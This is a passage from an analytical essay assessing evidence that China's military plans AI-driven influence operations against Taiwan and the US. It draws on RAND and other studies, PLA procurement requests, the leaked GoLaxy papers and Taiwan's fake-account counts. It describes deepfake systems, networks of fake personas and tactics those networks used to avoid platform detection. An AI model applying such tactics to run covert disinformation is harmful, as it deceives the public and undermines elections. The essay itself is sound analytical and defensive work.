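RAND has since provided part of the missing comparison. Its *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence for U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities* (2025), which summarizes interviews and a workshop with specialists, advises the Pentagon to equip its influence staff with generative AI. It quotes American joint doctrine, under which the armed forces use information "to affect the perceptions, attitudes, decision making, and behavior of relevant actors", who can be individuals, groups or whole populations. This is very close to what PLA writers mean by cognitive domain operations. Like those writers,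 the RAND researchers see a role for AI in both peacetime competition and war.

Some of the tools are similar too. The US Army has developed Ghost Machine, which lets operators deceive enemy soldiers by mimicking them. The 2011 PLA proposal to imitate enemy commanders' voices had much the same purpose.

One passage shows how easily an outsider could read too much into such a document. After describing Russian and Chinese campaigns meant to spread disinformation and disrupt elections, the researchers wrote that the United States needed the ability to detect these and also "to mount such campaigns where appropriate". A suspicious officer in Beijing could take this as advice to interfere in elections. The wording is more likely to be careless, and the same document describes an official whose duties include keeping material meant for foreigners away from Americans.

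The officer would also find requests from the military itself. According to The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025), US Special Operations Command wanted machine learning that could help it "influence foreign target audiences" and "suppress dissenting arguments".

Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) revealed that the US military had also acted covertly, using fake accounts posing as Filipinos to spread doubt about Chinese vaccines and medical aid while COVID-19 was killing people in the Philippines. The campaign ran from 2020 into mid-2021, according to Democracy Now!, and also targeted other countries. Scientific American's *The Pentagon's Antivaccine Propaganda Endangered Public Health and Tarnished U.S. Credibility* noted that the defense secretary had approved it.

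A Chinese analyst who applied the RAND method to this material would correctly conclude that the American military studies how to influence foreign publics and intends to do so. The evidence would in one respect be better than what American analysts have on China, because it includes published doctrine and a known operation with high-level approval. But none of it would show that the United States was planning to start a war. American analysts should be just as careful about concluding from PLA articles on bots and deepfakes that China is planning one.

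PLA writers have read too much into a rival's documents. Beauchamp-Mustafaga found an article that wrongly described a 2016 US Army manual as centred on gaining the advantage in the cognitive domain. Its authors seem to have copied the claim from other PLA writers without checking the manual.

But American conduct does not make a Chinese operation against Taiwan any less real or less harmful to the people it targets. These American documents also contain nothing like the *Military Art* plan, which uses influence to help capture a particular city. The comparison with the United States is most useful for showing that wanting to influence foreign publics is not in itself a sign of unusual hostility.

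### What PLA writers emphasise

*Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) draws on a broader sample of PLA writing. Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, reviewed all of the roughly 370 essays on military theory that the *PLA Daily* published in 2023. AI came up in 132 of them. He counted 40 that discussed its use in military decision-making, 27 on unmanned weapons, 14 on cognitive domain operations and 10 on situational awareness (a commander's picture of the battlefield).

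A year later, Takagi's *How China Views the Cognitive Element of a War for Taiwan* (2026) extended the analysis to essays from 2024. Takagi concluded that practical uses such as decision support and unmanned weapons dominate, and that China's most ambitious ideas, including the direct manipulation of senior leaders, "remain largely theoretical". His earlier view was more alarming. In *New Tech, New Concepts* (2022), he wrote that Beijing intended to use its new way of war to bring Taiwan under its control without a conventional war.

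This is good evidence that the PLA is not preoccupied with mind control, but weaker evidence that influence is a low priority. In 2023, cognitive domain operations received more attention than situational awareness, one of the practical uses that Takagi calls dominant. The count also covers only essays about AI, so it would miss a proposal to influence Taiwanese voters without AI. When *PLA Daily* authors do discuss cognitive domain operations, they mostly write about persuading large numbers of people, which a campaign against Taiwan's public would require.

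Takagi describes the *PLA Daily* as authoritative because it is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission. That makes it a good guide to what the leadership wants officers to think about, but it is less useful for learning how the PLA spends its money or which covert operations it runs.

Another broad survey seems at first to support Takagi. For *The People’s Liberation Army’s Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025. They found that PLA writers mainly wanted AI for "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it, and for moving supplies and maintaining equipment.

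However, the review focuses on these subjects because earlier research, including RAND's own, had already covered influence. Most of its 16 journals deal with weapons, computing or control systems, and they do not include *National Defense Technology*, which published Li Bicheng's designs for automated accounts and the Base 311 article on equipment. The review notes a "considerable amount" of existing PLA literature on propaganda and cognitive warfare. It shows that the PLA wants AI for targeting and logistics, but it cannot show how the PLA ranks influence beside them.

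### The danger of overconfidence

Beauchamp-Mustafaga's 2023 conclusions were more restrained than some of the texts he translated. He thought most of the new psychological warfare technologies were unlikely to change China's behaviour fundamentally or have major implications for the United States. He judged that improvements in faked content would add only marginally to the threat, and saw few concrete signs that the PLA was about to change its approach. He finished the research in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT appeared, so he may have underestimated how much easier convincing content would become to produce.

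Beauchamp-Mustafaga thought the most dangerous outcome would be "misplaced overconfidence" in Beijing. Chinese leaders might come to believe that data and cognitive modelling let them predict or steer an American president's response in a crisis. They could be especially tempted over Taiwan, where they would choose the time and place and could plan each move in advance. He suggested they might first test the method by seizing the Pratas Islands, a small Taiwan-controlled group in the South China Sea. If Washington then did something the model had not predicted, Beijing might react in ways nobody had planned for.

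This could happen even if Chinese leaders did not want a major war. They would only have to believe that they could threaten or use limited force and control what followed.

Some evidence suggests that the PLA would be more careful. Takagi found PLA writers well aware that bad data and enemy deception can mislead an AI system. They also discussed the risk that machines could escalate a conflict faster than politicians could control it. Wang and colleagues found similar worries about false signals and invented facts, but little discussion of escalation. Some of the writers Takagi read were much more hopeful and expected future AI to understand an enemy's intentions and possible actions.

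Even if the researchers are cautious, their warnings may not reach the people who make decisions. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (2025) argues that subordinates in China's system filter intelligence to suit the leadership. In 2024, Beauchamp-Mustafaga raised the possibility that Chinese agencies keep paying for ineffective influence campaigns because they think Xi wants them. Officials in that position have a strong incentive to report success, and leaders who hear only of successes might not learn that their predictions were wrong until they had acted on them in a crisis.

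## What procurement, leaked documents and observed campaigns add

Beauchamp-Mustafaga told the US-China commission in testimony in February 2024 that there was "no direct evidence" that the PLA had adopted generative AI for influence operations. Outsiders might have been unable to see it, the PLA might have been slow, or it might have decided the technology was not worth pursuing. Researchers in the Strategic Support Force, who would probably have supported such work, had published little about it. But he argued that the PLA could already use the technology. It could download foreign models, Chinese companies were developing an estimated 130 of their own, and even the original ChatGPT would have met its basic needs.

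Much more evidence has appeared since, including PLA purchase requests, internal papers from a company that listed Base 311 as a client, and counts of fake accounts aimed at Taiwan. People with money to spend have clearly been trying to get the tools that PLA researchers wrote about. There is still no publicly documented case of the PLA itself running an influence campaign with generative AI.

### What the PLA tried to buy

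Probasco and colleagues, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposal that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to select these from a larger collection of procurement documents, and a model to translate them into English. They then read a large subset, consulting the original Chinese. The requests range from translation software to submarine detection. The researchers did not count how many concerned influence, because some requests were vague and others served several purposes, so the total does not show how much the PLA cares about influence.

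One request was for an "intelligent deepfake system". The system would collect video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages and store them in a "fake sample library". An operator could search the library by describing an object or a behaviour, put a stored face or head onto someone in a video, and generate artificial scenes with voices. The number of languages suggests that at least some of the intended audience is foreign.

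The PLA also wanted to detect deepfakes. In one request, it sought four detection models and three sets of test data for a system that could recognise swapped faces and heads. An army needs such a system for defence if it expects an enemy to forge its commanders' orders. A forger could also use it to test fakes before releasing them.

Other requests were for what Probasco and colleagues call cognitive targeting. The PLA asked for a system that would use a language model to gather "cognitive domain information" from across the internet and analyse possible targets. It also sought a platform to simulate social engineering, or manipulating people into giving away secrets or access. Another platform would use "social circle topology" and records of who communicates with whom to map online communities, then show operators how a message might spread and opinion might shift.

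These requests match several steps of Liao Dongsheng's loop, especially collection and content creation, and the simulations are a modest version of the cognitive modelling that PLA writers hope for. None of the requests the researchers describe in this field is for software that would run fake accounts by itself, as Li Bicheng's design would. The PLA may not want such software, or it may build or buy it in secret.

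Some of the equipment was for use inside China. One request was for portable deepfake systems to use in Tibet, and another combined such systems with translating loudspeakers, drones that make public announcements and speakers mounted on vehicles. The researchers presume that the Tibetan system could be used to manipulate local opinion. A deepfake purchase is therefore not always evidence of plans against Taiwan or the United States.

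Most of the requests had small budgets, and many set deadlines of three to six months. Probasco and colleagues think that many were trials or prototypes and that the PLA may have expected little from each one. The requests do not show whether anyone delivered a working system or whether any unit adopted it.

Readers also cannot check the source documents. The requests are no longer online, and the researchers left out citations because of the material's sensitivity, though they invited anyone with questions to contact them. Readers therefore cannot tell which unit wanted the deepfake library or whether the quoted phrases are typical of the full text.

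Even so, a purchase request is better evidence of intended use than a journal article, because it comes from an office prepared to spend money. The deepfake and targeting requests support the claim that parts of the PLA mean to use these tools, but they are much weaker evidence of where and when the PLA would use them.

### The GoLaxy papers

GoLaxy is a Beijing data and AI company that sells systems for monitoring and influencing public opinion. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, researchers at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee, found 399 pages of the company's internal documents, which The New York Times first reported on in August 2025. Vanderbilt's national security institute holds the collection. Doublethink Lab, a research organisation in Taipei, has since analysed the documents, and The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network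 targeting Taiwan* (2026) describes its findings.

GoLaxy has close ties to the state. It is a spin-off of the Institute of Computing Technology at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's main scientific research body. Its chairman, Cheng Xueqi, is also the institute's deputy director, according to *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg 2026), a study of the Chinese companies that work in this field. A project overview in the papers lists GoLaxy's clients, including Base 311, the science and technology commission of the Central Military Commission, the Taiwan Affairs Office and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet.

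The entry for Base 311 connects the PLA's influence unit with a company that was developing AI-run fake accounts. This link is more direct than any evidence available in 2024, but the overview does not establish what the base bought. GoLaxy was already selling software for monitoring public opinion in 2009, and Base 311 could have been a customer for that alone. Ohlberg notes that military and intelligence units usually do not disclose detailed procurement information, so there may be no public record of what the base bought. For the same reason, the requests studied by Probasco and colleagues probably overrepresent work the PLA was willing to disclose.

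GoLaxy's main product, the "GoPro Intelligent Propaganda System", resembles Li Bicheng's automated loop. It is supposed to track political events and public mood, identify influential people, write material for particular audiences, and distribute it through hundreds of fake accounts controlled from one dashboard. A related project planned at least 100 fake personas that could converse in Mandarin, English and Hoklo (Taiwanese Southern Min). GoLaxy hoped its software could sound Taiwanese, which Lai Dongwei's 2017 guide had tried to teach mainland writers to do.

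In the files on Taiwan, Doublethink Lab counted profiles of 170 politicians, data on 75 political parties and about 23 million household registration records, a number close to the island's entire population. One project aimed to collect at least 50,000 news articles and classify the people in them as hardliner, friendly, swing or objective, with at least 1,000 key people in each group. The company could then link these key people to divisive campaigns. The papers also contain a weekly report from late 2023 that tracked 634,448 items of online content before Taiwan's presidential election.

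The papers also describe a dashboard for American elections, with data on every member of the 117th Congress, more than 4,000 political figures and 5,000 journalists. That Congress ended in January 2023, so the list was out of date by the time the papers became public. Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025) gives lower numbers from the Vanderbilt researchers, who found profiles of at least 117 sitting lawmakers and more than 2,000 other political figures and thought leaders. The higher figures may describe what the dashboard was meant to hold. Firstpost, an Indian news site, reported that nobody had observed a direct GoLaxy campaign in the United States. The profiles would be useful for both election interference and ordinary political research, as would the PLA's 2021 study of American politicians.

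Much of the description of GoPro comes from pitch materials, apparently written for senior leaders of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A company that wants money from its parent institution has good reason to make a prototype sound like a finished product. GoLaxy claimed to have filtered 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter users down to about 3,000 key actors around the time of the territory's national security law. This may be true, but finding influential users is much easier than changing what they or their followers believe.

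Analysts disagree about how much of the system was in use. Goldstein and Benson wrote in The New York Times that AI-driven propaganda was already "operational, sophisticated", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived; Vanderbilt experts call for action* says a little more cautiously that GoLaxy "apparently deployed" campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Doublethink Lab could confidently identify only four accounts that GoLaxy operated, partly because company engineers, named and pictured in the papers, had followed or befriended two of them.

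Ohlberg reports that the identified accounts were at an early stage and did not seem to be part of sophisticated campaigns. Across the industry, fully autonomous systems were still mostly in testing, and people still did much of the work with the help of software. The papers describe creating convincing accounts in large numbers as a bottleneck. To avoid detection, GoLaxy tied each fake person to one device and a stable internet address, and limited the account's activity to hours that fit one time zone. These measures make a network harder to find, but also slower and more expensive to expand.

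Language models have made propaganda much cheaper to write, but GoLaxy was apparently short of money and had trouble creating fake people on Facebook. The papers do not support Benson's argument, as Vanderbilt reports it, that the old limits of cost, scale and human labour "no longer apply" to propaganda.

The papers establish that a state-linked company collected detailed information on Taiwanese society, followed an election there, tried to build automated accounts, and had the PLA's influence unit as a client. This makes it more likely that the PLA intends to use such tools. There is still no proof that the PLA ordered a campaign that reached many real people.

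### Who is behind the accounts

A cluster of accounts on X, formerly Twitter, may clearly be Chinese without showing whether a military unit, a local government or another institution runs it. Beauchamp-Mustafaga's list of likely operators besides the PLA includes the Party's propaganda department and its United Front Work Department, the foreign ministry, and the ministries responsible for state security and the police. Ohlberg's research adds many local governments. Chinese officials can lose their jobs over a local scandal that spreads online, so even small cities with little international exposure want contractors to watch Western platforms and control thousands of fake accounts.

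Beauchamp-Mustafaga assumes that the PLA is one of the better performers, partly because investigators rarely attribute anything to it. Skilled operators would be hard to catch, but attributions would also be rare if the PLA were doing very little.

Taiwan has occasionally blamed the PLA directly. In 2016 it in effect accused the PLA Air Force of disinformation over a photograph that seemed to show Chinese bombers within sight of the island's highest mountain. The air force had posted the photograph, so attribution was simple. In 2018 Taipei blamed the Strategic Support Force for interfering in that year's local elections through social media. The accusation would fit the article that Base 311 engineers had published a month before the vote, but Taiwan released no specific evidence, and Beauchamp-Mustafaga considers the interference's effect very uncertain. Public evidence suggests that China's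 efforts in Taiwan's 2020 election achieved little.

### The 2024 election as a test

In September 2023, Marcellino, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues at RAND forecast how generative AI might change Chinese operations against Taiwan. They thought Beijing might have less need to bribe Taiwanese influencers or buy their accounts, because it could produce popular material of its own. They also expected it could do more "swarming", or flooding a discussion with comments or hashtags until other voices disappear.

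Shortly before Taiwan's presidential election in January 2024, Taiwanese officials said that China was circulating videos with AI-generated voices and fake presenters that attacked the outgoing president, Tsai Ing-wen. The forecast that Chinese operators would use generative AI to make their own material was therefore correct. But the officials blamed the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and the videos reportedly attracted little attention. Lai Ching-te, the candidate of Tsai's party, won the election.

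An election result is a poor measure of an influence campaign's effect, because voters have many other reasons for their choices and the campaign may aim to spread distrust without favouring a candidate. Low viewership is better evidence that a campaign had little effect, because people cannot be persuaded by videos they have not seen.

Other operations in 2023 did better. Microsoft reported that AI-made images from suspected Chinese accounts drew more engagement from real users than earlier material had. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute found a network of pro-China YouTube channels with AI voice-overs and an unusually large audience. Beauchamp-Mustafaga described both cases to the commission and took them as early signs that AI was improving Chinese operations. Neither finding was about the PLA in particular, and views and comments don't show that opinions changed.

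### Taiwan's figures for 2025

Taiwan's main intelligence agency, the National Security Bureau, counted 45,590 fake accounts in 2025, up from 28,216 in 2024 (Taipei Times, 2026). It also recorded over 2.314 million pieces of disinformation (Focus Taiwan, 2026), an average of about 51 per account, or roughly one a week. Some accounts were probably far more active than others, but the average is well below what automated accounts could produce.

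The increase of about 60 per cent could mean more fake accounts, better detection or both. The Bureau's totals also seem to depend on what it chooses to count. In October 2025, it announced more than 10,000 suspicious accounts and over 1.5 million pieces of disinformation, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. By the end of the year, the account total had more than quadrupled, while the disinformation total had grown by about half. A change of method or scope would explain this more easily than a sudden increase in new accounts.

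The Bureau reports AI-made memes and videos about subjects such as trade negotiations with Washington and Taiwan's energy policy, and it ties them to the island's 2026 local elections.

The Taipei Times account describes an effort that combines the resources of the Party, government, military and private companies, without singling out the PLA. Republic World's *Taiwan's Top Intelligence Agency Says China Using Fake News Sites, Bot Networks* (2026) reports that the Party's Central Publicity Department and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, directed marketing firms that built fake news sites and content farms. These firms resemble the companies in Ohlberg's study, and civilian agencies are apparently among their most important customers.

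The closest link to military activity comes from 29 December 2025 to 2 January 2026, when the PLA held drills near Taiwan and the Bureau detected 799 abnormal accounts spreading more than 19,000 messages. According to Focus Taiwan's *CCP paired Taiwan drills with cyberattacks, cognitive warfare* (2026), the messages encouraged doubts about the United States, Taiwan's armed forces and President Lai. This is what PLA theory recommends, since a show of force is more frightening to people who already doubt that anyone will help them. But civilian propagandists could have timed their posts to the drills without PLA direction, and the Bureau attributed the pairing to the Chinese Communist Party. The accounts averaged about five messages a day each, which a person could easily manage without AI.

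All these figures measure what the accounts produced. They do not reveal how many Taiwanese people saw the messages or thought differently afterwards.

### What AI companies and American intelligence add

AI companies can see how their customers prepare a campaign, which outside researchers usually have to infer from the finished posts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned and judged to be probably from China. This is evidence of Chinese influence activity aimed at Americans, but a Chinese origin is not enough to show that the PLA was responsible.

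Another OpenAI report describes a user who seemed to be connected to Chinese law enforcement and asked ChatGPT to help draft status reports on covert influence operations against domestic and foreign opponents. One draft mentioned 300 operators in a single province and similar teams elsewhere. The operators also ran Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on their own computers. OpenAI cannot see how they use those models, so its bans reveal only part of the activity and do little to stop operators who have alternatives.

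US intelligence agencies have linked the PLA to generative AI more directly. Their public 2025 Annual Threat Assessment judged that the PLA most likely planned to use large language models to create fake news and imitate people online, according to Garowe Online's *China poses biggest military, cyber threat to US, intel chiefs say*. This is an official judgement that the PLA intends to use what it studies, but it concerns plans rather than an observed operation.

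Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) pointed out that the next year's assessment left out disinformation. The omission is weak evidence that the agencies had changed their minds about China. Only two months earlier, Taiwan had reported the campaign that accompanied the New Year drills. The Pentagon had also recently judged that Beijing "almost certainly" regards cognitive domain operations as a key part of its pressure on Taiwan, as quoted in DKI APCSS's *Competing in the Cognitive Domain*.

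### The 2026 assessment of invasion plans

In its March 2026 assessment, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026) addresses the claim that China intends to start a war. It concludes that China's leaders "do not currently plan" to invade Taiwan in 2027 and have set no deadline for unification. It also judges that they would prefer to achieve unification without force, and that during 2026 they would probably keep trying to create the conditions for it "short of conflict".

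The agencies do not treat this preference as a promise. Beijing still threatens to use force if necessary, and publicly insists that its goal of "national rejuvenation" by 2049 requires unification. The PLA continues to develop plans and capabilities for seizing Taiwan "if directed to do so", and the agencies call its progress steady but uneven. They also report that Chinese officials recognise that an amphibious invasion would be extremely challenging, with a high risk of failure, especially if the United States intervened.

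ODNI's assessment is compatible with the Pentagon's 2025 finding that China expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. The Pentagon was describing the ability the PLA is working toward, whereas ODNI describes what the leadership has decided to do with it.

The public version gives the conclusion without the intelligence behind it, so outsiders cannot judge how well the agencies know the thinking of Xi and his closest advisers. The word "currently" also limits the conclusion to the present. Kowalewski warns in *Washington's China-Taiwan Annual Threat Assessment*, a commentary for a Taiwanese foundation, that Beijing may come to see force as necessary even if it would rather avoid it.

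According to ODNI, Beijing's decision on whether to invade Taiwan will depend on several factors, including the PLA's readiness, politics in Taiwan and whether the United States would intervene. Influence operations are meant to affect the last two. If they worked, China might get what it wants without an invasion. But if Taiwan seemed divided and the United States seemed unwilling to help, an invasion could also look less risky than it does now.
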